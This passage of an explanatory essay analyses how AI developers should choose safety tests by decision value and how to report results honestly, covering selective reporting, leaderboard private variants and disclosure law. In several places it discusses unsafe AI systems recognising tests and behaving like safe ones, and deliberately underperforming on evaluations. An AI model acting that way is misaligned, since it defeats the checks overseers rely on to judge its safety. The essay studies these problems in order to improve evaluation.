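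A test's value for a decision is the expected loss from deciding without it minus the expected loss from deciding with it. With 1,000 systems, half of them safe, and a loss ratio of 1, holding them all back would produce a loss of 500 units. If the developer deploys only those that pass the broad test, it holds back 25 safe systems and deploys 200 unsafe ones, for a loss of 225. The test reduces the loss by 275 units, or 0.275 per system. With the strict test, the developer holds back 350 safe systems and deploys 15 unsafe ones, for a loss of 365, so the reduction is 0.135 per system. These reductions equal the probability gains because both mistakes count equally when the loss ratio is 1.

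If the loss ratio is 5, holding everything back still gives a total loss of 500. Deploying the systems that pass the broad test would now give a loss of 25 + (200 × 5) = 1,025, so the developer should ignore the result and hold everything back. A test has no value for a decision that its results can't change, however much information it provides. The strict test would reduce the loss from 500 to 350 + (15 × 5) = 425, a reduction of 0.075 per system.

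From even odds, and with a loss ratio of at least 1, the value of either test is (s − uK)/2, or zero if that is negative. The two values are equal when

0.95 − 0.40K = 0.30 − 0.03K

which gives K ≈ 1.76. The broad test is the better choice below this and the strict test above it. The last column of the next table gives the value of running both, assuming that their results are independent given whether the system is safe.

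| Loss ratio | Broad test | Strict test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |

At a loss ratio of 5, the broad test has no value alone but adds 0.038 to the value of the strict test, because it catches some of the unsafe systems that pass the strict one. At a ratio of 10 or 20, neither test has any value alone but the two together do, so a developer who rejected every test with no value alone would miss a useful pair.

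For other priors, the preferred test changes when the loss ratio K is about 1.76 times the prior odds. A developer with a prior of 0.8 should therefore prefer the broad test until K reaches about 7. The sceptic with a prior of 0.2 should switch to the strict test when K reaches about 0.44.

This calculation treats a failed test only as a reason to hold the system back. In practice, developers often try to repair the fault and test again, so a test that shows where the fault lies is worth more than calculated here.

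### When one test is better for every decision

Sometimes a developer can rank two tests without stating a prior or a loss ratio. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if and only if adding randomness to the first test's results can generate the second's. In that case, the second test provides no useful information that the first lacks.

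The undiscriminating attack, for example, fails against 15% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A developer could match those rates by running the broad test, then reporting a pass for a random 15.5% of the systems that passed it and a random 6.4% of those that failed. The broad test is therefore at least as good as the attack for every decision.

A developer can't reproduce either the broad test or the strict test by garbling the results of the other. Garbling mixes passes with fails, so the likelihood ratio of a garbled result always lies between the ratios of the original pass and fail. On the broad test, those ratios are 2.375 for a pass and 0.083 for a fail. On the strict test, they are 10 and 0.72. Garbling the broad test can't produce a ratio of 10, and garbling the strict test can't produce a ratio of 0.083, so which test is better depends on the decision the developer has to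 make.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, tests can be compared using only how often they fail a safe system and how often they pass an unsafe one. If unsafe systems can have several different faults, the same garbling must turn one test's results into the other's for every fault, so one test will dominate another even less often.

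Blackwell's theorem also explains why so many averages are still in use. If one test dominates another, it has at least as much expected information gain, and it does at least as well on every other measure that averages the uncertainty left after a test in the same general way. The averages can disagree only when neither test dominates the other, and the theorem doesn't rank such pairs. Half a century after Lindley's paper, Ginebra's *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (2007) still reported no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

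### Cost and burden

Tests take money and time, and some interfere with a developer's business. In the simplest case, the developer expresses a test's cost in the same units as its value and subtracts the cost from the value. If a needless delay would cost $10 million and the loss ratio is 5, the strict test is worth $750,000. A developer who would have to pay more than that for it should look for something cheaper.

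Cost also affects which test to run first. At a loss ratio of 5, a developer running both tests would deploy only a system that passed both, so it can stop after the first fail. It will need the second test for 67.5% of systems if it starts with the broad test, but for only 16.5% if it starts with the strict one. Starting with the broad test is therefore cheaper on average only if that test costs less than about 39% of what the strict test costs.

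Regulators who require tests have to consider the burden they place on others. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks. EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what that could mean for testing. Mougan, Morlock and several of their co-authors work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

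A proportionate measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Under one proposal, a test is suitable if the regulator learns enough about the risk from it. That depends on whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the effort of building and running the test, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. A test is balanced if its burden isn't clearly out of proportion to what the regulator learns from it.

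Mougan and colleagues reject any single metric of informational value. A test can be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less about another, and its results vary with choices such as how testers sample. They recommend using a set of metrics, then judging whether the remaining differences matter for the risk, model and context at hand.

Blackwell's theorem also supports this conclusion, since no single number can rank all tests correctly for all decisions. But the theorem allows a single number for one decision. A regulator writes rules for many companies and purposes, so it has good reason to keep several metrics. A developer deciding on a particular release can list its options and the losses each could bring, then calculate one value for each test. Mougan and colleagues themselves illustrate necessity with a graph that plots effectiveness against burden, which requires combining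 the metrics first.

Mougan and colleagues apply their approach to the risk that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing methods test for this. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and shows the model which part of the code contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but testers have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues think each method is a reasonable choice, because each reaches some level of effectiveness with less burden than the others would need.

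They suggest beginning with the cheap method and moving to the others only if the first results are worrying or inconclusive. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown where it is probably couldn't do so unaided, so poor performance is reassuring. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because the hint makes the task much easier. Like the strict test, this easy task is one that few models "pass", in this case by failing the task, but those that do give strong evidence of safety. Since it is also cheap, it makes sense to run it first.

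Under this plan, an error at the first stage can end the testing too early. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited few buffer overflows until another team gave it better tools. If testers accept a poor score, they won't run the more demanding test that would have corrected it. The first stage therefore needs good tools and prompting, and some check for deliberate underperformance, even if this makes it more expensive.

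### Dividing a limited budget of trials

A developer also has to decide how to divide effort within a test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this using 824 recorded trials of an AI agent that handled airline bookings in 70 scenarios. They scored each scenario by how much a failure would matter, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. They then replayed the records to compare different ways of choosing trials by how many failures each would have found, weighted by these scores.

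The method estimates how often the agent fails in each scenario and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each trial, it randomly draws a plausible failure rate for every scenario, multiplies each rate by the scenario's importance score and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then updates the estimates with the result. Because the draws are random, the method sometimes runs a scenario whose failure rate is still very uncertain. It also uses features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment, to predict which untried scenarios are likely to fail.

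With 50 trials, 6% of the total, the adaptive method found 86% of the weighted failures that a method with perfect knowledge would have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The even method used about a third of its trials on 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed, while the adaptive method used under 3% on them.

A simpler rule achieved most of the gain. It usually chose the scenario with the highest product of importance and observed failure rate, and it found 82% with the same 50 trials. The adaptive methods' advantage over spreading trials evenly shrank as the number of trials grew. At 700 trials, even spreading found 81% of what the oracle would have, and the adaptive methods found nearly everything. These results come from one benchmark and an agent based on the older model GPT-4o.

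The score also counts a failure every time it happens, so a method can score well by running the same bad scenario repeatedly, which is of limited use to a developer who has already seen the fault. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. They also warn against treating a scenario with few trials and no failures as verified safe, because it is only unexamined.

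Measuring how often a system fails calls for a different use of the budget. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a benchmark of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. Running every task once could give the right average score, but the tester couldn't know that, because the other four runs of a task might have gone differently. They propose running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, for 1,100 runs in all, choosing which tasks to repeat before seeing any results. How often the two runs of a task disagree indicates how far the score can be trusted. This design gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

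A developer who would stop a release after one serious failure should concentrate trials where failures are likely and harmful. If the release depends on showing that the failure rate is below some limit, the developer needs a sample that represents all the scenarios. A developer can do both, but failures from the targeted trials shouldn't count toward the estimated failure rate unless the method corrects for how the testers chose those trials.

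### A procedure for choosing tests

These results suggest a way to choose:

1. Name the decision, the available options and the person who will decide. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to do this before building any test, and to ask whether the results will be the only basis for the decision.
2. State the safety claim, a range of reasonable priors and a range of loss ratios. Divide the loss ratio by the prior odds to find the likelihood ratio that would justify a release.
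3. For each available test, estimate how often safe systems and each kind of unsafe system would pass, given the results already known. Include the chance that an unsafe system recognises the test.
4. Drop any test that couldn't change the decision either alone or together with others. Drop any test that another one dominates at no greater cost.
5. Calculate the value of the remaining tests and combinations, subtract their costs and see whether the best choice stays the same across the ranges from step 2.
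6. Write down what each result will lead to before running the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks which outcomes would trigger actions such as blocking a release, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely.
7. Run the best test, update the probabilities and return to step 3. Stop when no remaining test or combination is worth its cost.

A developer can work out which tests it needs before paying for any of them. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and accepts a loss ratio of 20, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 5. Of the two tests, only the strict one provides that with a single pass. The strict test is worth 0.12 alone and the pair is worth 0.18, so the developer should run both if the broad test costs less than the difference of 0.06. An outside reviewer who starts at 0.5 needs a ratio of 20, which only the pair provides. A sceptic who starts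 at 0.2 needs 80, so even after two passes the developer would need a third test with a conditional likelihood ratio of at least 3.4.

### Invented probabilities

The procedure requires pass rates that developers rarely know, so a critic may say that it turns guesses into a number that looks like a measurement.

Kovařík and colleagues answer a similar worry about formal models of safety cases by pointing out that explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. Their coding-assistant example implies that a misaligned assistant would write about 100 insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses, so readers can ask whether that risk is acceptable. Readers can also challenge the assumption that the assistant behaves the same way during tests, which an informal argument might have left out.

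A developer can also calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 5, a pass on the broad test justifies a release only if fewer than 19% of unsafe systems pass it. Even if the true figure were half the estimated 40%, a pass on this test alone would not justify a release. For the strict test the threshold is 6%, so the estimate of 3% has less room for error. If the strict test flagged all of 49 independent faulty reference models, the developer could be 95% confident that the true figure was below 6%. Showing that it was below 3% would take about twice as many models.

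The margin for error is even smaller for test recognition. If unsafe systems recognise the strict test more than about 11% of the time and then behave like safe ones, a pass no longer justifies a release at this loss ratio. Nobody can currently measure that rate reliably, so the objection largely holds for a system that might recognise tests. The calculation is still useful because it shows that better evidence about recognition would help more than another test of the same kind.

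### Disputed loss ratios

People also disagree about the loss ratio, often because they stand to lose different things. A delay costs the developer revenue, while the public would suffer much of the harm from an unsafe system. No test can settle how to weigh lost revenue against that harm.

The disagreement matters only if it changes the choice. Starting from even odds, two people who estimate the loss ratio at 3 and 8 should both prefer the strict test to the broad one. If their estimates are 1.5 and 5, they should prefer different tests, and they will have to run both or argue about the losses directly. At a loss ratio of 100, even passing both tests wouldn't justify a release, so the two sides should discuss different evidence or a different kind of release.

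A developer who leaves out the loss ratio still makes a judgement about it. Releasing a system at 95% confidence makes sense only if the ratio is at most 19, so a developer who does this has in effect decided that an unsafe deployment is no more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay. If the developer publishes the ratio, people who would bear the harm can object to it.

A single ratio is too simple when a developer has more than two options. For example, the developer could release the system to a small group of users under close monitoring. This limits the harm if the system is unsafe, and evidence too weak to support a full release may justify it. Such options belong in the first step of the procedure because they can change which test is worth running.

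### Tests chosen because the system will pass

The calculation assumes that the developer wants to avoid both kinds of mistake. A developer under commercial pressure may mainly want permission to release. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds, has a loss ratio of 2 and approves any system whose test result justifies deployment. A pass on either test is then enough. The strict test has the higher value, 0.120 against 0.075, but the developer has an obvious reason to prefer the broad one:

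| Among 1,000 systems | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Systems released | 675 | 165 |
| Unsafe systems released | 200 | 15 |

The developer can gain from its choice of test without lying. If the regulator knows both pass rates and interprets every result correctly, her average confidence over all systems stays at 0.5 whichever test the developer picks. The developer still gains from the broad test because passes are common and each one raises her confidence just enough for approval. The problem gets worse if the developer also understates how often unsafe systems pass or reports only its successes.

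Calculating a test's value exposes the crudest choices, such as a benchmark that nearly every system passes, but it doesn't stop a developer from entering favourable estimates or choosing a convenient loss ratio. Kaur recommends registering the harms, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria in advance, which makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. But registration doesn't prevent a developer from choosing the broad test, since that can be registered in advance too.

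Kaur also calls for independent evaluation because she thinks no improvement in method can remove the conflict of interest. She wants outside evaluators to judge whether a test's design is good enough for the claim, so they need a say before the developer runs it. In this example, an evaluator who could choose only one test would choose the strict one. If the cost were low enough, the evaluator would require both, and 148 or 149 systems would be released, six of them unsafe.

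## Which results should a developer report, and in what form?

A developer can choose its tests well and still mislead readers by publishing only some of the results. The effect is easiest to calculate when the developer runs the strict test several times on one system, with new attackers each time, and reports only a run that the system passed.

### Reporting only the passes

After k independent runs, a safe system has at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.70ᵏ, and an unsafe system with probability 1 − 0.97ᵏ. Therefore

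likelihood ratio of a reported pass = (1 − 0.70ᵏ)/(1 − 0.97ᵏ)

| Runs (k) | Safe systems with a pass to report | Unsafe systems with a pass to report | Likelihood ratio | Posterior (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 83% | 14% | 5.9 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 46% | 2.2 | 0.69 |

Readers who assume there was only one run will end at 0.91 in every row. With 18 or more runs, a reported pass is weaker evidence than a single pass on the broad test.

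The full record can be much weaker evidence of safety than these corrected figures suggest. One pass in five runs has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but one pass in 20 runs has a ratio of 0.02. That is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, because a safe system would pass about six of the 20 runs. A reader who knows there were 20 runs, but is told only that the system passed, can't tell whether it passed once or six times.

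Readers seldom know k. If a reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have run the test once or 20 times, a reported pass has a ratio of 2.7. This is much closer to the ratio for 20 runs than to the ratio for one, because developers who run the test 20 times are far more likely to have a pass to report than those who run it once.

A developer can still get good evidence by committing to publish the result of one more test run before starting it. A pass on that run has a likelihood ratio of 10, no matter how many runs came before it.

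Choosing which claim to make after seeing the results does similar damage. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of harm, and the tests are independent and each has the same pass rates as the broad test. Then 99.4% of unsafe systems pass at least one. A single reported pass may support the narrow claim about that kind of harm, but it is almost no evidence that the system is safe overall.

If the developer sets the pass mark just below the score its system got, every system passes and the pass has a ratio of 1. The score is still as strong as it was, so a reader who has it can ignore the pass mark. An upper bound on the harm rate also avoids this problem if the developer fixes the formula in advance. With 520 prompts, the 95% bound is 0.57% after no harmful replies and about 0.9% after one, and either figure fairly summarizes its run.

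Choosing the support measure afterwards is less serious, because it changes only how strong the evidence looks. If one pass scores 0.09 on the plain difference and 0.90 on Z, a developer will be tempted to publish the 0.90, but a reader who has the underlying numbers can calculate the 0.09.

### Hidden entries on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

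The researchers measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. These trials are better evidence than the paper's simulation, for which it reports inconsistent results (a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another). The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

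Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the bias vanishes rapidly as users cast new votes. It promised that if more than ten models were in testing at once before a release, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena had not answered the main complaint, that companies could pick the highest scorer and quietly withdraw the rest.

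New votes remove the luck from the winner's score, as another run of the strict test would, but they don't show how the other versions did. Chatbot Arena measures which replies people like, so hiding the other versions' scores concealed no safety failure. Hiding scores on a safety test could conceal one, and readers would want to know if 26 nearly identical versions of a released model had failed.

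Outsiders can't count hidden attempts, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many there could be before a published result stopped being convincing. The same approach works for the strict test. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 5, a release needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5. A reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 5.3 after six runs and 4.8 after seven, so a reader only has to judge whether the developer is likely to have run the test more than six times.

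Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on another leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden attempts. One of the other three would also be unconvincing if the company had tried three or more versions.

Hidden attempts distort the reported result less when the versions are alike, because similar models tend to get lucky on the same questions. Yang and Chen calculate that, in their scenarios, 27 related versions have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't easily judge how alike the versions are. For one family of retrained models, the correlation between scores was 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether the calculation treated individual questions or whole subjects as the random sample.

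### Reading silence as bad news

In theory, developers might disclose everything without any law requiring it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and it applies to AI developers in the same way. Suppose five developers know how often their models cause a harm, and the rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1,000. If none of them publishes, readers assume each has the average rate, 3. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 then gain by publishing. Readers now expect an average of 4 from the remaining three, so the developer with a rate of 3 publishes too. The expected rate for the last two is then 4.5, so the developer with a rate of 4 also publishes, and readers can infer that the last developer's rate is 5.

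This works only if readers know that each developer has a result, can check what it publishes, and consider why a developer might publish nothing. Publishing must also take little money or effort. The first condition often isn't met for AI developers, because readers don't know which tests they ran.

The broad test shows how much this matters. Assume that every developer with a pass reports it, and that a reader starts at 0.5:

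| Share of developers that run the broad test | Reader's confidence after silence |
|---|---|
| All | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.40 |
| One in ten | 0.49 |

If every developer runs the test, withholding a failing result is as bad for a developer as publishing it. A developer whose system failed loses almost nothing by withholding the result if only one in ten developers runs the test.

Registering tests publicly before running them, as Kaur recommends, would help because readers could then easily see that a result was missing, even if no law required its publication. But a developer could run a test in secret first and register it only if the system passed. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to run the test or inspect the company's records.

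A developer may also withhold a result for an innocent reason, such as to avoid helping attackers. Readers who know this will treat a missing result as weaker evidence that the result was bad.

### The two pass rates behind a result

A developer may also hide a result because readers would misunderstand it. Failing the strict test lowers confidence only from 0.50 to 0.42, but "failed a safety test" sounds much worse to someone who doesn't know that 70% of safe systems fail it too. The developer can prevent the misunderstanding by publishing the result with the share of safe systems that pass (s) and the share of unsafe systems that pass (u).

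These rates are also the best answer to the disagreement between support measures. A reader can combine them with their own prior, p, to calculate the share of all systems that pass and the posteriors after a pass and a fail:

e = ps + (1 − p)u

q = ps/e

f = p(1 − s)/(1 − e)

All nine measures use only these six quantities, so a developer who reports all six doesn't have to choose a measure, and a sceptic can reject the developer's prior.

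A developer should report a test's pass rates for both safe and unsafe systems, because tests with the same score can differ greatly in how much a pass raises confidence. A score of 0.27 on Nozick's measure could come from pass rates of 30% for safe systems and 3% for unsafe ones, or from 95% and 68%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Reporting only the likelihood ratio of a pass is better, but it doesn't show how much a fail would lower confidence. Pass rates of 90% and 9% give the same ratio of 10 as 30% and 3%. Starting from a confidence of 0.50, a fail would lower it to 0.10 with the first pair of rates, but only to 0.42 with the second.

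Developers should report the counts behind their pass rates as well as the rates themselves. For example, a developer might report that its system passed one of three runs of the strict test, while 18 of 60 acceptable reference models and 3 of 100 faulty ones passed a single run. Readers can then calculate that the system's one pass in three runs has a likelihood ratio of 5.2, and see roughly how uncertain that ratio is. If the faulty models had different faults, the developer should report separate counts for each fault, so that readers can weight the faults by how common they think each one is.

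### When nobody knows how often unsafe systems pass

Developers often don't know the rate at which unsafe systems pass a test, but a developer with some faulty reference models can still publish an upper bound on that rate. If the bound for the strict test is 6%, for example, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 5. The bound applies only to faults like those in the reference models.

A developer with no reference models can still publish how low the rate would have to be for a pass to justify release. This doesn't show that the rate is that low, but it gives critics a specific number to dispute.

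The remaining option is a verbal grade, like those in the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case. Grades avoid false precision, but readers can easily forget the qualifications attached to them. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses the "medium" risk rating that OpenAI gave GPT-4o for persuasion. Someone who saw only that rating would not know that the model's written arguments only marginally crossed the line from low to medium, or that its spoken ones stayed in the low category.

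Developers could make grades more informative by attaching a numerical range to each one. "Moderate" might mean a likelihood ratio between 3 and 10, for instance. Two reviewers who disagreed about a grade could then see how far apart they were.

Samadi also argues that a report should state what the testers compared the system with, which rule turned the result into a rating, and whether safeguards were active. A clean result with safeguards on is evidence about the whole system, but the model may behave quite differently without them.

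### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model before using a clean result in a safety case:

| Topic | Fields |
|---|---|
| Set-up | The harm and the threat it represents; how testers tried to draw it out; what counts as one trial |
| Counts | Independent trials; harmful results; replies per prompt |
| Overlap | Correlation between related trials; effective sample size |
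| Upper bounds | The ordinary 95% bound; a bound adjusted for overlap |
| Sensitivity | The smallest difference the testers planned to detect; the chance of detecting it |
| Decision | The strength of evidence required, with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it |
| Discrimination | How often the procedure draws harm from a faulty reference model; how often from an acceptable one; bits of evidence per trial; the likelihood ratio of the result |
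| Reach | The strongest claim the design supports; how far the prompts differ from each kind of real use; how consistent the model is when testers reword prompts; how well new kinds of attack succeed |
| Rarity | Whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible clean result to rule out |

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents reported how much the trials overlapped. She calls the review preliminary, but it suggests that readers usually can't calculate the simplest upper bound on a harm rate.

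Developers already hold the counts needed for the form, but probably not the data for the discrimination fields, which depend on trials with reference models. They could publish the counts now and add the other fields as they measure them.

The form uses the same symbol for the number of replies per prompt and the number of related trials in a group. A developer who wrote ten prompts from each template and took one reply to each could therefore enter 1 and make no correction for overlap. The form also has no field for earlier runs, so a developer could fill in all 22 fields for the only clean result in 20 attempts. It needs a field for the number of runs and model versions tested, including abandoned ones.

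### Other reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a published report contains enough detail to assess the quality of the test. Kaur's form is more useful for calculating how strong a result is.

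Later proposals make it easier to compare reports. *Evaluation Cards* includes an index of 35 developers that lists how many models and benchmarks each has reported. A reader could use such an index to notice when a developer stops reporting a test. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) recommends that leaderboards show, next to each entrant's score, which details the entrant disclosed. It also warns that a paper can disclose every detail and still use the wrong benchmark for its question.

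Any list of required tests needs regular revision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends reporting scores on harder benchmarks, because leading models now do so well on the traditional ones that their scores barely differ. The harder benchmarks will eventually have the same problem.

Developers also define similar measures differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three report on this, but Anthropic defines some measures in its own way, which makes comparison harder. The audit itself scores disclosures from 1 to 5 but defines only the two ends of the scale, so the scores in between depend on the auditors' judgement.

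### What the law requires

The most detailed official rules are in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, although the Office can allow up to 15 more business days. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also explain how the testers ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how its scores compare with people's.

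The duty to report all relevant results directly addresses selective reporting, though the developer first decides which results are relevant. Signatories must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Random choice stops a developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples are too few to check a harm rate. If 10% of a test's outputs showed a problem, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including one.

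Signatories must justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable and explain their choice of any outside evaluators. If they rely on particular methods to comply, they must also keep a record of why they chose them and provide it on request. The record could cover the choice of tests, but the Code does not explicitly require a developer to explain why it ran one test instead of another. The public gets much less than the AI Office, since signatories publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

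*California SB 53* (2025) applies its fullest reporting duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must justify any material change to its safety framework and any redaction, but not its choice of tests.

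SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing one passing result and hiding 19 failing ones could break this rule, but the law doesn't mention selective reporting, so a court would have to decide.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 explicitly requires developers to publish how often safe and unsafe systems pass their tests. A developer could therefore follow both and still leave the public unable to calculate a likelihood ratio.

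### What developers should withhold

Some details should stay private. A list of successful attacks would help people who want to misuse the model. If the test prompts become public, later models may learn the answers in training or learn to recognise the test, which would make a pass weaker evidence of safety.

The reasons for withholding test details apply mainly to prompts, attack methods and transcripts. They seldom justify hiding the number of runs, the number of harmful replies or the overall pass rates, which reveal little about how to attack the system. It is harder to decide whether to publish separate rates for each fault, because a developer that reports its tests usually miss harm in a particular language also shows attackers where to look.

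Developers can give reviewers evidence that they can't publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share details of their tests with government safety institutes. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep sets of test prompts private and control access to them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that a developer should disclose that restricted evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and let trusted outsiders examine it where possible. It also says that reviewers need more access when a wrong decision could cause more harm.

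The public still has to learn something from such a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four options: publishing nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Publishing nothing lets the developer hide the result, as with an unregistered test, because readers don't know there is a result to ask about. With only a statement, readers know that the review took place but not what the reviewers found. Developers and reviewers may disagree about how much to publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report about a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

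Readers usually need at least a summary, which should include facts that only someone with inside access can check. A reviewer who can see a developer's records can count how many times the developer ran each test and on how many versions of the model. Publishing those counts wouldn't reveal any prompts, and it would let readers correct the likelihood ratio of a reported pass.
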